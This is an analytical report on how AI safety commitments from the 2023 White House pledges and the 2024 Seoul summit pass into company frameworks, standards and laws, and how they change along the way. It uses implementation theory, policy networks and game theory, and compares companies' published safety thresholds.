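# How AI safety commitments are adopted and altered by developers, standards bodies and governments

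## What an AI safety commitment is and who handles it

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers and governments about how they will handle the risks of the most capable AI models. Most date from 2023 or later. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight promises from seven American companies, and in May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a more demanding set from sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul. Companies signed both sets voluntarily, and neither set included a penalty for breaking a promise.

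The promises concern frontier AI, which the companies in Seoul defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". What counts as frontier therefore changes as the technology advances, and a model that qualified in 2024 no longer does.

After an AI safety commitment is signed, company staff write it into an internal policy, committees of engineers turn parts of it into technical requirements, and officials and legislators incorporate it into codes and statutes. Many of these people had no part in making the commitment. They write for different readers, and the wording changes as they adapt it.

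### Four terms

A commitment is a public statement by a company or government that it will do, or refrain from, something specific. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the July promises, companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". An outsider can check whether those reports were published. In the next promise, they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which barely meets the definition because almost any conduct would satisfy it.

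Adopting a commitment means formally taking it on by signing, publishing or enacting it. The two host governments announced in Seoul that sixteen organisations "have agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", which is adoption by signature. OpenAI adopted the White House promises by publication when it reprinted them on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*.

Alteration is any change in what a commitment requires, whether it makes the commitment weaker, stronger or different in scope. The White House promises changed within two months. In July, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", so they applied to nothing then on the market. By September, when more companies signed, the White House had a new text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covered models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced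 by the company making the commitment". The new wording therefore applied when a company behind the leaders released its best model yet, which the July wording could have left out.

An implementation gap is the difference between what a commitment says and what the organization that made it does. The White House signatories' commitments included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen signatories on evidence the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have decent reasons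 to keep security details private, so the true gap may be smaller than the scores suggest.

### What the White House asked for in July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Their eight promises, in condensed form, were to:

1. Red-team major new models, meaning that insiders and outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. The tests were to look at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias.
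2. Share information about risks with each other and with governments, through a forum that they would set up or join.
3. Guard unreleased model weights against theft, including theft by employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other markers so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for.
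7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

These commitments require very different amounts of effort. The fourth obliges a company to set up a bounty or a prize, while the eighth describes work that most of the signatories would have wanted to do and advertise anyway.

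The companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The drafters therefore expected codification, the writing of a voluntary commitment into law, from the start. But *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, left open whether the promises would become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". It also noted that the announcement contained nothing on open-sourcing models or on the principles by which a company decides to release one. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the promises called for outside oversight, but nobody had settled who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that no one had created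 a mechanism to monitor the promises.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024. The promises lasted longer than President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded.

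### What companies promised in Seoul in May 2024

The Seoul signatories came from a wider range of countries. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine from the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral) and China (Zhipu). On 7 February 2025 the UK government added more names to its page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to twenty.

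At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the companies all restated the eight White House promises, in shortened form, as "current best practices". They also added a deadline and three outcomes. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, gives the full wording. Each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

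Under Outcome 1, on identifying and managing risk, companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced, and explain with examples how they had chosen them. They could base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed them. They would describe the safeguards meant to keep risk below the thresholds and the steps to follow if a model reached one. They also promised to keep investing in their ability to do all this.

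Under this outcome, companies make the strictest promise in either document. If safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, they undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise but added that regulation would have to accompany it. His caution seems right, because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", then assesses its own model against them and judges whether its own safeguards suffice. A company that sets its thresholds very high can keep the promise without ever halting development or deployment.

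Outcome 2, on accountability, is a single paragraph in which companies promised to maintain internal governance, assign roles and provide enough resources. This makes them accountable to their own management, and the paragraph gives outsiders no role.

**Outcome 3: transparency.** Companies promised to report publicly on how they were carrying out the other commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would "divulge sensitive commercial information", if they judge the harm from publishing to be out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, including their home governments. They must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

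The signatories also said that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the changes and the reasons for them.

### Developers, standards bodies and governments

Developers, standards bodies and governments handle AI safety commitments. Developers, the companies that train frontier models, make most of the commitments and write the frameworks.

Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European pair CEN-CENELEC, are organisations whose committees agree technical requirements. They signed neither pledge, but developers promised to work with them. The American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), which covers the July 2023 announcement, mentions this promise in its subheading. The promise concerned only a technical framework for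 telling AI-generated sound and images from human ones. For safety in general, the companies undertook only to adopt shared standards through whatever forum they joined.

Governments convene the companies, later write the laws, and make promises of their own. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of public AI safety institutes. Twenty-seven countries and the EU also aimed to develop shared risk thresholds in time for the French summit.

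Evaluators and industry associations work between these three. Evaluators test models or examine what developers have published. Some are public bodies, like the UK's AI Safety Institute, which depends on companies for access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed to pre-release testing at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit had not given access by April 2024. Other evaluators are private, like the non-profit METR. The main industry association is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members at the time of Wang and colleagues' study (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had all signed commitments in both Washington and Seoul.

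An actor network is the people and organisations that carry a commitment forward, and the ties between them. The Frontier Model Forum is a standing network with lasting membership and its own staff. The Seoul summit was an ad hoc network that two governments assembled for two days.

### From pledge to law, and back

A safety commitment usually starts as a pledge, then moves into a company framework, and later into technical standards, codes of practice and law. The commitment on thresholds has followed most of this route. In Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds without agreeing what they should be. The version of Anthropic's framework current in late 2025 set one at a model able to "significantly help" people with an undergraduate science background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets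 such passages beside the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The EU code calls for "measurable" thresholds, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers their thresholds.

The European code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to its chairs in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A harmonised standard goes further than a code because a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the EU law in question.

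Real commitments often take these steps out of order. Some developers wrote frameworks before the pledge to write them. METR introduced the idea in 2023 and a first company tried it that September, eight months before the Seoul summit, where many developers promised to do what a few already did. While the European code was still in draft, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matched the code's proposed safety measures with passages from documents that over a dozen companies had already published. California skipped the standards stage. The office of Senator Wiener, the author of SB 53, said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety practices that developers in the state had designed for themselves.

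Laws can also change the company documents that helped shape them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. New pledges have also followed legislation. On 29 September 2026, a year after California passed its law, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, much as the Biden White House had said in 2023. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French text in November promising shutdown mechanisms, which a French safety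 group criticised as toothless.

### Four kinds of change

Narrowing a promise reduces the models, risks or companies it covers. The red-teaming promise became narrower between Washington and Seoul, although the Seoul passage looks like a repetition. The July 2023 signatories had agreed to red-team for societal harms such as bias, as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. In Seoul, the signatories promised to red-team "for severe and novel threats", and societal risks remained only as a subject for research.

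A promise is delayed when someone rewrites its deadline or when the deadline passes without action. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed in December 2025 that six Seoul signatories had still not published a framework, ten months after their deadline, the French summit. Two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined only three days before the summit, so the deadline was never realistic for them. Because nobody had changed the text, this delay is also an implementation gap.

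A change to a commitment adds discretion when it gives the holder more room to decide. In September 2023 the White House told companies to test for the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a condition that was not in the July text. The condition is sensible, since an image generator has little to do with radiological weapons, but it lets the company decide what is relevant. The same revision made red-teaming and information-sharing subject to privacy law, regulation and "contractual obligations", and companies choose which contracts to sign.

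Strengthening a commitment means adding a duty, a date, wider coverage or legal force. For example, the September 2026 accord gained deadlines in December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House task force and the companies agreed that internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators must be in place by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences for a company that misses these deadlines are unknown.

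One revision can strengthen a commitment in some ways and weaken it in others. The September 2023 text extended coverage to the next flagship model of companies well behind the frontier, but let those companies judge which dangers were worth testing for. Whether Cohere or Stability AI committed to more than Google had promised in July depends on how each company used that judgement.

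## Why promises change as they pass from one group to another

Political scientists and sociologists had explanations for why promises change long before any company made one about AI. They disagree about the cause, and therefore about the remedy. Some blame the number of people who must agree, some blame the way a few people come to speak for many, and some blame partners joining and leaving.

### The arithmetic of many approvals

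*Implementation* (1973), by the American political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, studies a jobs programme that went wrong in Oakland, California. The federal Economic Development Administration was to fund a hangar and a terminal, where a private company would lease space, expand and hire workers from minority groups. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that the money was available, local leaders seemed willing and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky thought the causes were ordinary. "Agreements had to be maintained after they were reached," they wrote, and a long list of people had to give their approval.

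Suppose a plan needs n independent approvals, each with probability p. The whole plan then succeeds with probability p^n. If n is 30 and p is 0.95, the result is about 0.21, so the plan fails about four times in five even though each approval is very likely. Pressman and Wildavsky counted thirty decision points in Oakland and, because many of them required several parties to agree, seventy agreements in all. The chance of getting all seventy is about 3% if each has a 95% chance, and about 50% if each has a 99% chance.

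Few of the people in Oakland opposed the project. Pressman and Wildavsky listed the reasons why someone who supports a goal may still delay it: other work comes first, a colleague they depend on feels no urgency, they disagree about who should lead, they have legal or procedural objections, or they agree but lack the power to act. All of these can arise with AI commitments. A security engineer may fully support guarding model weights but have to finish a product launch first.

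Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that people who hear "no" can ask again. If each approval gets two independent tries, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9975, and all thirty succeed with probability of about 0.93. This result depends heavily on the tries being independent. Someone who refused on principle in March will probably refuse again in April, so the second try adds little.

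Bowen described other tactics. Officials can package approvals together. If thirty approvals become ten packages, each as likely to pass as a single approval was, the chance of success rises from 0.21 to 0.60. Officials can also start a bandwagon, in which early approvals make later ones more likely. If the first five approvals each have a probability of 0.95 and the other twenty-five each have a probability of 0.99, the chance of success is again about 0.60. Or they can scale back the policy so that more people approve it.

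It is unclear how much of this applies to real programmes. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the model's probabilities had no empirical basis and that the original model fitted only one special case. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another, whereas the model assumes that their approvals are independent.

Another problem with applying the model to AI safety commitments is that it treats every approval as a pass or a fail. A company's lawyers rarely reject a promise to test an AI model before release and are more likely to send it back with "where appropriate" added. This is Bowen's policy reduction, which makes approval more likely by changing what is approved. The arithmetic fits better if it tracks how much of a promise's force each group preserves. If a promise passes through five groups and each preserves 90% of its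 force, 59% is left at the end, and asking again does not help because no group has refused.

A law that needed many approvals to pass is also hard to weaken, because weakening it requires approvals too. George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as more actors must consent. By this reasoning, a company's own policy should be easy to adopt and just as easy to alter, since the same few executives can do both.

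### Speaking for other people

The French sociologist Michel Callon was more interested in who does the agreeing, and on whose behalf. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, followed three marine biologists who wanted to rebuild the declining scallop stocks of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. In Japan they had seen scallop larvae anchor themselves to collectors in the sea, where they could grow out of reach of predators, and they hoped to repeat this at home. By "translation" Callon meant the process through which people with different aims come to act as if they had a common one. He divided it into four steps:

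1. Defining the problem, which he called problematisation. The biologists asked whether the local scallop would anchor itself as the Japanese one did. They argued that the fishermen needed the answer to protect their living and that other scientists needed it to advance their knowledge. Callon's name for such a question is an "obligatory passage point", because each group can reach its own goal only by going through it.
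2. Attracting allies, or interessement. The biologists put out collectors for the larvae, showed the fishermen's representatives how far stocks had fallen, and presented their work to colleagues.
3. Assigning roles, or enrolment. This took bargaining. The fishermen's representatives accepted that the fleet would leave the experimental area alone, and the biologists adjusted their equipment until some larvae anchored.
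4. Speaking for the group, or mobilisation. A few larvae now stood for all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates for all the fishermen.

The alliance then broke down. In later years the larvae mostly failed to anchor, and one Christmas Eve fishermen took the scallops that their delegates had agreed to protect. The delegates had made the promise sincerely, but the fishermen they represented had never made it themselves.

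Callon described scallops and fishermen in the same terms, a principle he called generalised symmetry and one that many readers find hard to accept. It is still of some use here. When a company states that its model is safe to release, it treats a limited set of test results as representative of everything the model will do in use, much as the researchers Callon studied took a few larvae to represent all the scallops in the bay. Callon's argument about people applies more directly. The person who signs a safety commitment speaks for security engineers, product managers and future chief executives, most of whom took no part in it. If Callon is right, trouble should come late, when those people have to give something up to keep the commitment, and it should surprise the person who signed.

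His account rests on one case, and it explains a collapse better than it predicts one. The four steps do not show in advance which delegates will lose their followers.

Groups can also keep using the same word after they stop meaning the same thing by it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China, published from 2023 to 2025. They linked terms that appeared within fifteen words of each other more often than expected by chance. The term most closely linked to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts. They concluded that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different objects: a product to certify in the EU, a system to optimise in the United States, and part of the country's social and technical infrastructure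 in China.

Word associations alone can't support that conclusion. The texts include laws, executive orders and strategy papers, which would differ in vocabulary even within one country. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the contrast comes from the language. But a weaker claim is plausible and matters for international pledges: governments can sign the same sentence about safety and then do different things, each believing it has kept its word.

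Some scholars think a degree of reinterpretation is healthy. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, by Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), traces duties in the EU's AI Act through three levels. Legislators write a duty in general terms so that it covers many situations, regulators and standards bodies spell out what it means for particular technologies, and engineers turn the result into software requirements and tests. They argue that nobody can remove the uncertainty in advance, and that within reasonable bounds it is useful, because developers, auditors and officials work out what a duty means by negotiating over it. Fixing the details too early would cut that learning short.

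They accept that uncertainty has drawbacks, such as delayed investment and uneven preparation by companies. Their argument is less helpful for telling learning from dilution. A rule about testing might lose a requirement because engineers showed that the test measured nothing, or because the companies sent more people to the meetings than anyone else. The new text could be identical in both cases, so an outsider would need to know who proposed the change and what reasons they gave.

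### Issue networks and policy communities

Callon's delegates failed because they could not bring their followers with them. Whether delegates can do so depends partly on the kind of group they belong to, a subject political scientists have long debated.

Hugh Heclo argued in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* (1978) that policymaking in Washington involved issue networks, webs of people who know and care about a subject and who move in and out of the discussion, with nobody clearly in control. These networks were larger and looser than the "iron triangle", a common picture of policymaking in the 1970s in which a congressional committee, a government agency and an interest group settled matters among themselves. Observers who looked only for triangles missed them. Issue networks bring in more expertise and criticism, but they also make it harder to settle anything, because there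 is always another informed person with an objection and no fixed membership to hold to a deal.

In *Policy Networks in British Government* (1992), David Marsh and R. A. W. Rhodes placed issue networks at one end of a scale and policy communities at the other. Both are ideal types, and most real groups fall somewhere between them.

| | Policy community | Issue network |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Very few members, who deliberately exclude some groups | Many members with a wide range of interests |
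| Frequency of contact | Frequent, on all matters that concern the policy | Varies in frequency and intensity |
| Continuity | Members, values and results persist | People come and go |
| Agreement | Members share basic values and accept the results | Some agreement, but constant conflict |
| Shared resources | Every member has something to trade | Some members have little to offer, so the others consult them without bargaining |
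| Control over followers | Leaders can deliver their own members | Leaders' control varies |

The rows on resources and control matter most for commitments. Members who have something to trade can withhold information, money or cooperation from a partner who breaks a promise. Leaders who control their organisations can make promises that their staff will carry out. By these measures, the Frontier Model Forum is closer to a policy community, and an AI summit is closer to an issue network.

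Policy communities keep some promises and neglect others. For decades after the Second World War, Britain's agriculture ministry and the National Farmers' Union ran farm policy together and maintained price support for farmers through changes of government. Consumer and environmental groups had little say. Farmers could rely on what the ministry told them, but people who wanted cheaper food or cleaner rivers had no comparable assurance, because no one making the policy had given them one.

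Keith Dowding argued in *Model or Metaphor?* (1995) that labels such as "community" explain very little about how a group behaves, which he attributed to its members' resources and bargaining power. His objection is a fair warning against assuming that a standing group will keep its promises just because it meets regularly, since members who lose nothing by breaking an agreement can attend every meeting and still ignore it.

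### Formal rules and everyday practice

Promises can change in wording or meaning, but the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a case in which the wording stays the same and people do their work without following it. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. A hospital or company without the expected committee looks negligent, and may lose funding and goodwill, whether or not the committee would improve anything.

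Rules with this origin can get in the way of the work. Managers then decouple the rules from the work, keeping the rules on paper while staff carry on much as before. They state goals vaguely, leave the details to professionals, and avoid close inspection, which might reveal the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that schools and hospitals tend to count the students they teach and the patients they treat, and pay less attention to how much the students learn or how many patients recover. This can work without anyone lying, because people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

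Meyer and Rowan's theory applies to frontier safety frameworks. Governments, customers and investors now expect a leading developer to have such a framework, so a company has reason to publish one even if its managers doubt the value of its contents. The theory implies that the gaps between commitments and practice will be widest where outsiders cannot check. Wang and colleagues gave low scores for protecting model weights, which fits that prediction, but the scores could also be low because companies keep their security practices secret.

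In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished organisations that fail to follow their rules from those that follow them faithfully although the rules do little to achieve their purpose. A developer could run every test in its framework on schedule and still learn almost nothing about the danger that prompted the tests. An auditor who checks whether the company followed its procedures will catch a skipped test but may pass a useless one. Ineffective procedures are especially hard to spot for severe AI risks, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that they worked.

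### What happens when partners may leave

People who keep a promise because they expect to deal with each other again have less reason to keep it when one of them is about to leave. Game theorists can quantify this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two developers have each promised to finish safety testing before releasing a model. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one breaks it, that developer gets 5 by reaching customers early and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1. In a single round, a developer gets a higher payoff by breaking the promise, whatever the other does. Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in the computer tournaments he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), which showed how cooperation can develop when the same players meet repeatedly.

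Suppose each developer keeps the promise until its partner breaks it, and then never cooperates with that partner again. Let d be the weight a developer gives the next round relative to this one, and s the chance that its partner will still be there. The next round with the same partner then has weight d × s. Assume that if the partner leaves, its replacement knows nothing of the past and treats the developer the same whether or not it kept the promise. Rounds with a replacement then don't affect the developer's decision, so they can be left out of the calculation.

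Keeping the promise is then worth R / (1 − ds), and breaking it is worth T + dsP / (1 − ds). Keeping it is at least as good when

d × s ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, the promise holds if d × s is above (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. For a developer with d = 0.8 whose partner has a 0.9 chance of staying, d × s is 0.72 and the promise holds, because keeping it is worth about 10.7 and breaking it about 7.6. If the chance of staying falls to 0.6, d × s is 0.48 and the promise narrowly fails, because keeping it is worth about 5.8 and breaking it about 5.9. The developer has the same patience and payoffs in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from its partner's chance of staying. The break-even point for this developer is s = 0.625.

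The model leaves out a good deal, including how hard it is to see what a partner does. If a broken promise is detected only half the time, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, which the stable pair at 0.72 still meets. If it is detected three times in ten, the threshold is about 0.77 and even the stable pair falls short. Promises that outsiders can check, such as a promise to publish a report, should therefore last longer than promises about internal security.

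The model also keeps payoffs fixed, but in AI they may change. If being first to release a much more capable system raises T from 5 to 9, the bar rises to 0.75 and the stable pair fails again, even with the same partners and full visibility. A commitment made when the leading companies were far from a valuable breakthrough could break as they approach one.

The model also does not distinguish between organisations and the people in them. A company may stay in a group for years while its head of safety changes three times. It then matters whether each successor knows about the earlier promises and feels bound by them. Minutes, published texts and a permanent secretariat help newcomers learn who kept their word. With good records, high turnover may do much less damage than the formula implies.

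Meeting the threshold does not guarantee cooperation, either. Two patient developers who expect to deal with each other for decades can still settle into mutual distrust, since neither gains by being the only one to wait. The players in this game can also only keep the promise or break it, with no way to agree on an easier one.

### Whether lasting groups keep promises or soften them

Theories disagree about that missing option. On one view, stable membership preserves promises because members who expect to meet again have a reason to keep their word. They also remember what they agreed and learn over time how to get their own organisations to comply. High turnover removes these advantages, so on this view commitments should last longer in standing networks than in ad hoc ones.

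On the other view, lasting membership lets insiders soften promises together. The trust that makes it safe for a company to keep a burdensome promise also makes it safe to propose relaxing it, because the other members will not tell the press. If every member finds the promise burdensome, they can all gain by weakening it at the same time without betraying one another, while people outside the group lose.

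Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite treated this as a dilemma for regulators in *Tripartism* (1991). They argued that the conditions that encourage an inspector and a company to cooperate also encourage the company to capture the inspector. Rotating inspectors makes capture harder, but it also disrupts honest cooperation. They proposed giving public interest groups a full part in the process, with the same information as the regulator and the power to act against a company if the regulator does not. In Marsh and Rhodes's terms, that means admitting members that a policy community would normally exclude.

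If stable membership preserves promises, the groups with the fewest departures should make the fewest changes to their dates, thresholds and duties, and promises should tend to weaken after a member leaves. If members soften promises together, several members of a stable group should loosen similar commitments at around the same time, with nobody leaving and little public objection from the others. Both patterns could appear in the same group, because members have good reason to keep the promises they value from one another, such as sharing warnings about attacks, while relaxing those that mainly protect outsiders, such as a promise to stop development when a model becomes too dangerous.

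## How companies turned a shared pledge into their own frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had less than nine months to publish a safety framework. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum at the time, said that only a promise to adopt one particular policy would have been better than the Seoul commitments. It also complained that people talked about which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans contained.

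### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed the pledge. Several other companies published theirs in the days before the French summit. METR's list from about that time includes ten of the sixteen original signatories, although OpenAI still called its framework a beta and xAI had released only a draft. Of the four companies that joined in February 2025, Magic had a framework and Nvidia did not. Nvidia published one within weeks. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same number in December.

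| What the company had published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework, out by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (as a draft) |
| A framework, out by March 2025 | Nvidia |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

According to METR, IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models small enough to run on a phone or similar product. All the signatories had promised a framework "focused on severe risks", with no exception for companies behind the frontier, and Cohere and Naver published one. IBM and Samsung could say in their defence that the Seoul text covers only frontier models, which leaves a company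 that builds none with little to write.

Two of the six companies that had not published a framework still lacked one in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, recommends that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) each publish a full framework. The index does not cover the other four.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories shortly after the deadline. It judged that ten had not fully met the pledge. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. Six original signatories, counting IBM and Samsung, had no framework, so the other four that fell short, probably including Meta and xAI, seem to have published something incomplete. The grades are one organisation's opinion, but they suggest that a count of published documents overstates how much of the pledge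 companies fulfilled.

### One clause in three frameworks

The Seoul clause on thresholds, in the wording that AGORA archived, requires each company to decide when a severe risk becomes intolerable, but it names no specific risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that governments had agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. Companies had a February deadline, however, and had to write their own.

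Amazon, G42 and Microsoft make a good comparison because METR's December 2025 list shows no revisions to their frameworks, whereas Meta's had reached version 1.1 by July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Amazon and Microsoft both use the term "uplift" for the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get elsewhere, and the abbreviation CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The quotations below come from METR's comparison of the policies.

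| | Amazon | G42 | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, automated AI research and development | Biological threats, offensive cybersecurity | CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy |
| Trigger for weapons | The model would enable a "non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" | The model helps someone with "only introductory biology experience" develop a biological weapon, or helps design far more damaging new ones | Four levels. At "high", the model gives "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person with a known weapon or to an expert with a new one |
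| Required response | The development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" | "Substantially enhanced safeguards" | The level informs "decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" |
| Who decides or hears first | Evaluators report to the senior vice president for the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel | A governance board of four: the chief responsible AI officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel | Senior executives to whom the company delegates authority over risk |

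Suppose a model can reliably guide a physics graduate through making and using a known chemical weapon. The model would cross Amazon's threshold, because the graduate is not an expert in the subject. Microsoft would probably rate the model "high", because Microsoft gives a science degree as an example of medium skill. G42's list, which the company called an initial one, doesn't cover this case because it has no entry for chemical weapons. If the weapon were biological, G42's threshold would be relevant, but someone would have to decide whether a physicist has "introductory biology experience".

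The three companies also organised the decision differently. At Amazon, the executive responsible for building the model is among the first to learn that it has crossed a threshold, whereas no one on G42's board has a title that suggests they build models. Both arrangements fit the Seoul text, which only requires companies to assign roles and resources.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR compared all twelve frameworks and looked for nine elements. In the December 2025 version, it found three of them in every framework.

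| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
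| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Three of the twelve companies published frameworks without capability thresholds, the most common way of keeping the Seoul promise. They did not necessarily break the promise, because the text also allowed other kinds of thresholds, such as estimates of risk.

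Companies also differed in how much of the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model they adopted. Only six (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have conditions for halting both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have them only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere for neither. A company that stops developing a model will presumably not release it, so the lack of deployment conditions at Magic and Nvidia may matter little. A company that halts only deployment can keep training a dangerous model and using it internally, and someone could still steal it.

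METR's table records whether a framework has a passage on each subject, but the passages vary greatly in strength and content. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Cohere instead concentrated on malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Meta treats automated AI research as a way a model could get better at other dangerous tasks, not as a danger with its own threshold.

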